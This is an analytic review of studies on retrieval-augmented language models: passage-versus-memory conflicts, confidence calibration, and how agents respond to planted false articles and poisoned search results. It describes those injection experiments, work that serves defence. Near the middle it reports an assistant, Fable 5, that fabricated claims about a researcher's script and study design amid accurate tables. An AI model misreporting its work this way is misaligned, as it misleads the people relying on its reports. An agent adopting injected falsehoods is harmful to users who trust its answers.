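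Their own system takes the model's knowledge down before the passage can drown it out. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the passage, and does so six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it is guessing. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reads the question, the passage and the notes, and reports separately what the passage supports, what it knows itself, and its conclusion. Finally, a classifier gives each candidate answer a probability *P*, and the operator's π adjusts the candidates that come from the passage:

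$$\frac{P'}{1-P'}=\frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Here π₀ is the share of right passages in the classifier's training data, which was 0.25. If the classifier gives the passage's answer a 40% probability and the operator sets π to 0.7, the odds grow sevenfold and the probability rises to 82%. The system commits to its best candidate only if that candidate's probability exceeds 50%.

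Pham Van and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark they built from facts in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Each question comes with the right facts, with a needed fact missing, with a false fact replacing the true one, or with both flaws. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Test | Model | New system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Qwen3.5-35B | 45.3 | 29.4 (best rival) |
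| GRACE | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0 | 27.5 (best rival) |
| Housing law | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.0 | 11.4 (ordinary prompt) |

Most of the improvement came from the notes. When a passage was false but Qwen could answer the question unaided, it answered correctly 8% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 67% of the time with the notes.

The model's own answers were wrong on 60% of the 1,000 yes/no questions in the housing-law test. That is worse than chance, so its notes were of little use. Setting π to 0.99, which makes the system trust nearly every passage, raised the score to 8.8, still below the ordinary prompt's score. Private documents such as the shop's policies are probably similar to housing law, since the model knows little about them.

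The operator also has to estimate π, for example by checking a random sample of passages. If 90 of 100 are right, the true share probably lies between about 83% and 94%. At that level, though, the system offers little advantage over a fixed rule. With Qwen, it clearly beat the best fixed rule only when no more than 75% of the passages were right, and its lead vanished as the share approached 100%. In a well-kept document store, believing the passage is already close to the best strategy on average. Using a single π for the whole store also means treating the 30-day and 14-day policies alike.

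### How often false passages prevailed in ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how six models responded when a passage conflicted with their own knowledge. Its more than 1,200 questions cover drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a web page, and the excerpt containing the answer served as the passage.

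The researchers then distorted the answers to varying degrees. They multiplied numbers in the doses, records and news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The model answered each question once without the passage and once with it. The table covers the cases in which either the model's answer without the passage or the passage's answer was right, but not both. In the remainder, the model gave a third answer.

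| Model | Passage wrong: followed it | Passage wrong: kept own answer | Passage right: followed it | Passage right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

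The abstract's claim that models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time" holds only for the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus did so half as often, yet it followed correct passages as readily as GPT-4o. Opus was therefore better at telling when to believe a passage, not just less willing to believe passages in general.

Models did respond to the things that ought to matter, but weakly. The further a false value lay from the truth, the less often they adopted it. They also followed the passage less when they had been more confident without it. Wu and colleagues measured that confidence by token probability, the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Each rise of 10 percentage points lowered the rate of following the passage by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Bayes' rule calls for much more. With a source at *r* = 0.7, a model that goes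 from 50% to 90% sure of its own answer should cut the passage's chances from 70% to 21%, or about 12 points for every 10. (Token probabilities are not well calibrated, so the comparison is rough.)

A system can use the same probabilities to choose between the model's answers with and without the passage. A simple correction keeps the answer with the higher average token probability, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on questions where the model or the passage was right. But the raw probabilities are hard to compare because they bunch together when the model has a passage and spread out almost evenly when it doesn't. Converting each probability to a percentile among answers of the same kind, with or without a passage, and comparing the percentiles raised accuracy to 75.4%. Randomly switching back to the model's own answers, at a rate that produced the same amount of stubbornness,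 reached only 57.5%.

With the correction, GPT-4o's errors from following a wrong passage fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but its errors from ignoring a right one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. These percentages use a different base from the table's. The correction helps overall on ClashEval because 89% of the records that Pham Van and Tran used from it contain a false passage. It could do more harm than good in an ordinary document store if false passages are much rarer there.

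The results for their own system show how much the mix matters. On ClashEval with Llama, it scored −29.1, well ahead of several rivals but behind GenRead, a method that ignores the document. GenRead scored −9.5 by abstaining on 62% of the questions, but it trailed by 54 points on the unaltered documents. The classifier, which was built to correct misplaced trust, also transferred badly. It was overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

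### Why the early studies disagreed

Researchers had long disagreed about whether models favor their stored knowledge or the passage they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time, with a 2023 study, in which they followed the passage 96% of the time. The proposed explanation is that the earlier study used clumsy passages and the later one used fluent ones.

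In the earlier study, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 models, which are small by today's standards, on a set of questions with passages. They then replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. Models trained on one standard question set reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. The paper's main result is this range rather than any single figure of 47%.

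Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models. They had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch, such as one naming Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and describing its royal palace. When given two such passages and none supporting its stored answer, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time, which is the source of the 96% figure. GPT-4 kept its stored answer 8.9% of the time, and the small Vicuna-7B did so 44.9% of the time on a set of true-or-false reasoning questions.

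Coherence explains part of the gap. Xie and colleagues also gave the same models passages with words swapped, and the models mostly kept their stored answers. Such passages can still contain many clues to the old answer, as in a sentence that says London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument.

Clumsy swaps can't fully explain why models kept the original answers, though. Longpre and colleagues measured how often a model gave the original answer, as a share of the times it gave either the original or the swapped one. The share was 29.5% for questions from the training set and 1.5% for new questions whose answers had never appeared in training. The swaps were equally clumsy in both cases, so something else must account for the difference. Training had taught the models the original answers to the first set of questions. On those questions, the share also rose with model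 size, from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

Training data can also change how often a model follows a passage over its own knowledge. Adding word-swapped examples to the training data cut the rate of answering from memory from 29.5% to 2.6% and improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Longpre and colleagues considered this a solution because they wanted models to follow the passage. But if a shop's files contained an outdated policy, the same training would make the model more likely to follow it.

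*Three Regimes* acknowledges that its new experiments leave the coherence question open, because they don't vary how well the passage is written. They do test what happens when the model's own answer is already in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions about films, books and people, and put one blunt false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Unaided, these models could answer only about half to three-fifths of the questions, so they often had no correct answer to abandon.

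In another version, the model answered first and met the false sentence in the next turn. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%, while Gemini's barely moved. Fame now made a difference, with GPT-5.5 accepting the false sentence on 94.6% of the most obscure third of the questions and 71.0% of the most famous third. Bayes' rule requires a difference in this direction, since a model is more likely to be right about a famous film, but 71% is still a high rate of accepting one unsourced sentence.

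Xie and colleagues found a similar effect when they put a passage for each side into the prompt. GPT-4 kept its stored answer 65.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. They call this confirmation bias, which seems a little harsh, because two equally reliable passages on opposite sides cancel out, and a model that was fairly sure beforehand should return to its first answer. ChatGPT's behavior is harder to defend. It kept its answer 43.0% of the time with one passage on each side and 63.3% with two on each side, although the evidence was balanced both times. However, some of the added passages came from Wikipedia and may have been more convincing.

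### The same conflict in a different task

Instructions can override all of this. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 of the questions with a false sentence and told them to answer only from the document, as the FaithEval test does. All five adopted the false answer almost every time. When the models were told instead to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%. The drop was much smaller for the two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Llama 4 Maverick still adopted the false answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

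Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got a much less reassuring result from a similar instruction. They found questions that a model consistently answered the same way, then placed the same conflict in five tasks. In one, the model must copy a sentence from the passage. In three others, it must answer from the passage, from its own knowledge, or from both. The fifth imitates ordinary RAG, giving the model two opposing passages and no rule about which to prefer.

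When GPT-5.2 had to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge. With a passage that contradicted it, the model scored 71.8% if the passage was implausible and 33.7% if it was plausible. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, while an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

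The two studies tested different models, but their results probably differ more because of the materials. Jeripity Venkata used single false sentences and warned of errors, and GPT-5.5 resisted at least 94% of them. Sun and colleagues used full, plausible passages from collections in which people had checked that both answers were defensible, and GPT-5.2 failed on two-thirds of them. An instruction to ignore the document works better when the document is flimsy. An outdated policy page isn't flimsy, so the result from Sun and colleagues is the safer guide.

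Sun and colleagues also repeated the same passage several times in a prompt, which improved scores when the task was to answer from the passage. In tasks that called for both points of view, the remaining errors leaned toward the answer that appeared more often. A copy adds no evidence, so under Bayes' rule the repetition should have had no effect.

### Facts that change

A model should also defer to a source more readily on facts that can change. Suppose that when its training ended, it was 95% sure where a baseball player was born and 95% sure which team he played for. His birthplace can't change, so in the two-answer case, a source with *r* = 0.9 that contradicts the model should raise the probability of the other birthplace to only 32%. Players do change teams, so a year later the model should perhaps be only 60% sure of the team. If the same source contradicts it then, the probability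 of the other team should rise to 86%.

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. It used 2,380 Wikidata facts that changed in 2025, after the training cutoffs of nearly all the tested models, and a similar number of facts that stay fixed. A language model wrote short true and false passages about each fact. For example, a model should accept a passage reporting Juan Soto's move to the New York Mets, but reject one that changes his birthplace from Santo Domingo to Havana.

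Six reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, accepted false passages about fixed facts 58% to 94% of the time, even though the prompt asked them to evaluate the passage critically. Whether a model had known the answer beforehand made little difference.

The written reasoning shows where the process breaks down. In a sample of fixed facts with false passages, Qwen3-8B noticed a conflict in only 17% of cases, although it knew the answer to half of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, considered whether the fact could change in 79% of cases but used that to settle the conflict in just 3.5%. (Another language model did this counting, and it agreed with human readers 94% of the time.)

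Prompting the models to consider whether facts had changed made them mention change much more often. On facts that had changed, the prompt raised GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers from 63.7% to 74.5%. On fixed facts, the model accepted false passages about as often with the prompt (57.5%) as without it (57.8%). The models seem to have taken the prompt as a reason to accept new information, but not to reject it.

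That habit would not protect the shop. Return policies do change, so a model might reasonably treat a retrieved policy as newer than its training data. If the passage is the old 30-day version, this reasoning leads to the wrong answer. The model also needs some indication of which version came later.

### When the passage is right

Researchers or language models wrote the false passages in most of these experiments, and real search results are messier. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanovic and colleagues (2025) built DRUID, a dataset of real claims and the evidence a search returned for them. People labelled whether each piece of evidence supported the claim. Invented datasets exaggerated features that are rare in real text, which inflated the measured influence of passages on answers. No single feature of a passage predicted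 its influence well, though properties related to its source did better.

The percentages above are therefore likely to be too high for messy web evidence. They are less likely to be too high for a shop's old policy, which is short, fluent and directly relevant, much like the invented passages.

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested the case retrieval is meant for, where the model is wrong and a real passage is right. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had malaria in 1873, while the passage gives cholera. Across six question sets, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of such cases, far less often than Longpre and colleagues reported. The study included no false passages, so it doesn't show whether the models would resist them.

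The models still made mistakes when reading the passages. Llama 2 and Mixtral corrected their wrong answers about 77% of the time, and in roughly another 20% of cases they replaced one wrong answer with another. They were also more likely to keep their original wrong answer if it appeared somewhere in the passage. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that a model's prior beliefs can interfere with its reading.

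Stronger models make this mistake too. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. Wallat and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on facts that had changed, giving it a true passage with the new value. It still repeated its answer from memory for 19% of these facts. Some of those answers will have been correct, since it got 11.5% of these questions right from memory.

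Whether adopting false answers or ignoring true ones does more harm depends on how often the passages are right. The following estimates apply GPT-4o's rates from *ClashEval* to 1,000 hypothetical disagreements in which either the model or the passage is right, but not both. If the passage is right in 800 of them, GPT-4o adopts about 122 false answers from passages and ignores about 33 true ones. If the passage is right in 950, it adopts about 30 and ignores about 39. When a document store is well maintained, a change that only makes the model less likely to accept passages could easily add more errors than it removes.

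## Does retrieving text make a model more confident than it should be?

A model should become more confident when it reads a good passage. Being 90% sure of the shop's return period is reasonable if nine in ten such policies are current. A model is overconfident when its confidence rises more than its accuracy does, or stays high when the passages are bad. The evidence for the second problem is better than for the first.

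### Searching compared with running code

Xuan and colleagues made the most direct comparison in a pilot study of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They tested it without tools, with a tool, and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards right answers) with that tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a code runner for mathematics. The confidence figures cover only questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

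| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: no tool / tool / trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool / tool / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 87.9% / 90.1% / 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 85.9% / 91.1% / 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 96.8% / 91.5% / 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 5.8% / 19.8% | 96.8% / 90.4% / 87.9% |
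| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 97.1% / 91.3% / 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code runner made it less confident in them. Both differences between the first and last settings were statistically significant but fairly small. The model was already very overconfident without search: it was 88% sure of its wrong answers to Natural Questions.

Accuracy on Natural Questions nearly tripled over the same comparison, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy may well have shrunk. Xuan and colleagues don't report calibration without search, but if the model's average confidence without search was about the same as its confidence on those shared errors, the gap was roughly 72 points (87.9 − 15.5). After training, the ECE was 0.528, so the gap was at most 53 points. For HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article,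 the same estimate gives 67 points before and at most 70 after. Search therefore probably reduced overall overconfidence on Natural Questions and left it about the same on HotpotQA, while raising the model's confidence in its remaining errors on both.

Overconfidence depends heavily on the quality of the search. On a separate set of factual questions, the trained model got 34.8% right when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.610. With live web search, it got 76.2% right, so even if it had been certain of every answer, it would have been overconfident by only about 24 points.

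Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to their feedback. Faulty code often crashes or returns an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and nothing in the results indicates that the model's answer is wrong. They suggest that the model treats the search itself as a check on its answer and mistakes vocabulary shared by the passage and the question for support.

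This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They used the two tools on different kinds of questions, so the difference between trivia and mathematics may partly explain the contrast. The untrained model also did much worse at mathematics with the code runner than without it, and repeated failures may simply have lowered its confidence. A better test would keep the questions fixed and vary the feedback, for example by having the search tool report when it found nothing useful.

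*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers another explanation for overconfidence, which is that agents justify actions they have already committed to. This could happen with or without a search tool. The agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, but the paper found it was still useful for ranking answers.

### When the extra passages are bad

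Liu and colleagues tested how different kinds of passage affect confidence. They first ran ordinary retrieval on four question sets with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using both a keyword retriever and an embedding model. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across these combinations of model and retriever ranged from 0.409 for Llama 3.1 8B with keyword search to 0.583 for a small DeepSeek model with embeddings. Errors on the yes/no questions were much lower, between 0.167 and 0.270.

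They then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two bad ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the bad passages contradicted the correct one, calibration got much worse, but average confidence hardly changed. With two passages supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right answer, a careful reader would have become less sure, whichever answer they chose.

Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. They also made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, lowering AUROC by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for a DeepSeek model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the amount of text alone gives the models false certainty. A survey quoted in *Uncertainty Decomposition* reports that agents' stated confidence also becomes inflated as their context grows.

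The main experiments didn't test the models without retrieved text, so they can't show that retrieval made them more overconfident. They show that confidence didn't fall when the evidence got worse. The experiments also always included the correct passage, whereas in the shop's case the old policy might be the only passage the model sees.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested what happens when no passage helps. They gave models ten irrelevant passages, chosen to look like good matches for the question, and counted refusals as well as answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B without any extra training:

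| Passages supplied | Questions refused | Answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 41.1% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 16.8% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 86.3% |

With only irrelevant passages, the model refused to answer far more often, but it didn't get much better at choosing which questions to refuse. It refused 35.5% of the questions that it should have been able to answer from its own knowledge, and only about half of its refusals were on questions it couldn't answer.

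The answers it still gave were much worse than before. Whether they were also more overconfident depends on how one measures confidence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that they were, based on how often 16 repeated answers agreed. But they also used four prompts that asked the models to state their confidence. With all four, the Brier score was better with ten irrelevant passages than with none, in both the English and the Chinese tests. With one prompt, it improved from 0.445 to 0.139 on the English questions. These scores exclude refusals, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing questions it would otherwise have answered confidently but wrongly.

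The two studies can be reconciled. Liu and colleagues always included a passage with the answer, and Zhou and colleagues' model never refused once it had one. Irrelevant text seems to lower a model's confidence when no passage contains the answer, and to raise it when one does. A model would probably not refuse when given an outdated policy, because the policy is on the right subject and appears to answer the question.

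### Evidence that search helps

The strongest figures in favour of search come from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked models to work out the missing label. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right on its own and 89.3% with web search. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 45.0% to 88.3%, and its tendency to overstate the experts' confidence fell by more than half.

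However, this tests whether a model can recover other people's confidence, not whether it knows how far to trust its own answers. The published reports also print the label in brackets right after each statement, so a search engine could have found the original sentence with the answer attached. Lacombe and colleagues did not control for this, and I suspect it explains the jump to almost 90%. I would expect a smaller improvement if the model had to judge the strength of the evidence from separate studies.

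Lacombe and colleagues also found that longer thinking made the problem worse. As they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as they thought, mainly because they explored alternatives and reconsidered earlier steps. The two results needn't conflict, since the first concerns experts' labels and the second concerns a model's own answers. Neither shows whether thinking longer about a stale passage would help.

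Forecasting gives a fairer test, because nobody can look up the answer in advance. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 events on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on elections, economic figures, sports and so on. Each model made forecasts at five points before an event was settled, with and without web search. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date, and the models did not see the market price. Lee and colleagues compared each model's Brier score with that of the market:

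$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Brier}_{\mathrm{model}}}{\mathrm{Brier}_{\mathrm{market}}}$$

A score of 0 matches the market, and a negative score is worse. Search improved the overall score of all ten models by 0.14 to 0.59, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time.

The topic made a larger difference. Search helped every model with economic figures and sports, but hurt seven of the ten in politics and six in science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 without search, almost matching the market. With search it scored −0.484, meaning its Brier score was about 48% higher than the market's. Perhaps political news contains a lot of commentary that seems informative but isn't, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

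Each topic had only 30 events, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the differences between topics could partly be chance. Because the Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, a worse score in politics could mean that search made GPT-5.2 overconfident or that it led the model to favour the wrong outcomes. Still, the overall improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that search generally makes probability estimates worse.

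### Frontier agents in a data room

Most of the models discussed so far are small or older. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested a flagship model from each of six laboratories in September 2026. The agents worked in a "data room", a folder of invented financial documents such as credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates. They had tools for searching and reading the files, and answered each of 41 questions three times. Some questions depended on which version of a document was in force on a given date.

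In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it held everything. The agents gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The averages below come from combining the confidence groups that Sánchez reports and leave out the few answers without a confidence figure.

| Model | Accuracy: clean / buried | Average confidence: clean / buried |
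|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9% / 78.9% | 98.5% / 97.7% |
| Fable 5 | 89.4% / 77.9% | 91.8% / 88.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% / 80.5% | 91.5% / 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% / 74.0% | 92.4% / 85.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2% / 67.5% | 99.9% / 93.8% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9% / 74.0% | 95.6% / 94.5% |

Burying the evidence lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points but confidence by only 1 to 7, and the gap between the two widened for all six models. With buried evidence, the models gave a confidence figure for 167 wrong answers. That figure was 80 or more for 120 of them and below 50 for only 15. No agent declined to answer, but the required format called for an answer and abstaining earned no credit.

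Some agents' confidence was much more useful than others'. When Qwen3.8-Max reported at least 90% confidence with buried evidence, it was right 93% of the time. When it reported less than 60%, it was wrong all ten times. GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers and got 81% of those right, so its confidence barely helped a user decide which answers to check.

Sánchez then audited the grading software, and the results weakened several of these findings. The software checked whether the agent's answer contained the expected answer or a listed variant, so it often rejected correct answers in another form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting the obvious equivalents changed 46 of the roughly 1,470 grades from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. The grading of a third question required a detail that the question didn't ask for,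 which favoured the three models that included it anyway.

After Sánchez removed the two defective questions, only Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.1-Pro still had a clear drop in accuracy. Gemini's drop was 17.9 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 29. Gemini was the only model whose entire range was above its drop in confidence, and only barely. A provisional regrading also cut the share of wrong answers with confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%, and the models' ranking changed too. However, a substantial number of confident wrong answers remained under every grading method Sánchez tried.

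The audit also includes one incident from outside the test. While helping Sánchez prepare the paper, Fable 5 gave him accurate tables from the result files. In the same tone, it also misdescribed what one of his scripts did, told him that the study had no test of longer chains of reasoning, and based an analysis of likely criticisms on a study design it had not checked. The model admitted that "the tables were real; the fabrications were mine" after Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the files.

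This is a single case, and the agent invented the false claims rather than taking them from a retrieved document. But it shows how spot-checking an agent's work can mislead, because someone who checked only the numbers would have found them correct and might reasonably have trusted the rest.

### Do models have doubts that they don't state?

A model that reports 98% confidence every time might still contain an internal sign that the text it was given is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) looked for such a sign in small Qwen and Llama models. They gave the models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to tell the altered conversations from the originals.

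The probe had an AUROC above 0.98 for every model, and above 0.91 on kinds of error that were not in its training data. The models' answers did not reflect what the probe detected. The four ordinary models never hedged in 258 attempts each. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often whichever value they gave.

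The evidence does not fully support the implication in the paper's title that the models knew and kept quiet. The same probe could not predict which altered conversations would end in a wrong answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Regenerating the altered step reduced the share of cases the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve to match. The models contained the information but may not have been using it, and Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can extract it.

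There is also reason to doubt that probing would work for retrieved text. A wrong sum conflicts with arithmetic the model can do itself, but the shop's 30-day policy doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned, so there may be no internal sign for a probe to find.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) asked whether models would act on doubt supplied to them. Four open models solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. At the first mistake, their average confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of first mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B, and at fewer than 2% in the other three models.

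Theron then cut the solutions off just after the mistake, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The 10% figure raised the share of right answers by 3.7 points for Mistral 7B and 22.5 points for Phi-4. So the models could respond to doubt, even though they rarely expressed it at the right moment. But inserting 10% after a correct step made them abandon sound work, and Llama's share of right answers fell from 81.8% to 68.8%.

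Adding doubt is therefore worthwhile only if it lands on real errors often enough. If it rescues a share *g* of the wrong cases and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, the proportion of warnings that must be correct is

$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

For Llama, *g* was 10.2 points and *h* was 13.0, so at least 56% of warnings must be correct. The threshold was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

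These thresholds come from mathematics, and those for retrieval could be very different, but the same calculation applies. Suppose 5% of a shop's 1,000 passages are stale, and a checker flags 80% of the stale passages and 5% of the current ones. It flags 40 stale passages and about 48 current ones, so only 46% of its warnings are correct. At Llama's threshold, those warnings would do more harm than good.

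## Why does the top-ranked result carry so much weight?

A search tool gives an agent a ranked list, and the agent chooses which results to open. The ranking mostly reflects similarity to the query rather than reliability, so a shop's old returns policy can rank above its new one. An agent that starts at the top and stops early may therefore read only the old policy.

### One false article among thousands

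Shah and Ozgur measured how much harm a single false article can do as the top search result. Their four invented worlds contain 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Six OpenAI models answered each of 587 questions about these worlds ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of the first search. The models could use their search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds.

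One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles on different sites give the right answer, $2.5 million per violation. A false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and calls the true figure "widely misreported". In one run, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

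| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two mini models could answer almost no questions even without the false article, so the evidence comes from the other four. With it, GPT-5 lost 72% of its accuracy and GPT-4o lost 86%.

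The agents searched hardly any more with the false article than with ordinary results. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 without it. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high, so calibration got much worse. This happened even though the prompt advised the agents to compare sources and warned them to "Be skeptical: not every source is reliable".

People who used the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur treat this only as a check that the questions were answerable, and it can support little more than that. The sample was 50 questions from one world. Each question came up in both conditions, so some people may have remembered an answer they had already found.

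### Was it the rank?

The design has one important gap: whenever the false article was present, it was in first place. Write *A*₀ for accuracy without the article, *A*₁ for accuracy with it in first place, and *A*ₖ for accuracy with it at some lower rank *k*. Then

$$A_0-A_1=(A_0-A_k)+(A_k-A_1)$$

The first bracket is the harm the article does just by being there, and the second is the extra harm from moving it to the top. For GPT-5 the total is 46.9 points. Shah and Ozgur never measured *A*ₖ, so their results can't show how much of the total comes from each. They acknowledge this and call anchoring on position (giving too much weight to whatever comes first) a hypothesis. They also describe the result as a "lower bound on vulnerability", which seems backwards, because if rank matters, first place should be close to the worst case.

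The article's content may explain much of the harm. It addresses the exact question, and in the penalty example it gives the agent a reason to distrust the true articles. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) shows that convincing text can mislead a model without a ranking. On the study's "hard" level, GPT-5 recognised 95.3% of false claims as false, but only 24.6% after the fabricated evidence for them had been refined over five rounds.

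Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rank directly in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* and found that it made almost no difference. They added documents supporting a false conclusion to the search results of "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The agents never adopted the conclusion without these documents. They adopted it in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread out, and 64.5% when they were at the back.

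Other properties of the documents mattered more. Agents adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when it appeared in what looked like a research paper, and 37.5% when it appeared in a social media post. Timing had the largest effect. The rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began, with other reading still to come, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

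*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) also reports no significant effect of rank in a check on Gemini-3-Flash. In one of two setups, the model endorsed manipulated web content in 77.3% of cases when the content was at the top of the results, 63.6% when it was in the middle and 76.7% when it was at the bottom. But these percentages suggest only about 44 cases per position, which is too few to rule out a difference of ten points.

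The result from Zhu and colleagues may not apply to the invented worlds, because rank can determine which answer an agent sees first only if the search results contain more than one. Some of the false conclusions Zhu and colleagues used rest on studies or events that never happened, so the ordinary search results may have contained nothing that directly contradicted them. Shah and Ozgur's true articles, by contrast, offered a rival answer.

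### Swapping two search results

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions about small invented worlds, such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of search results always held the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one on something else. Only the order of the first two changed.

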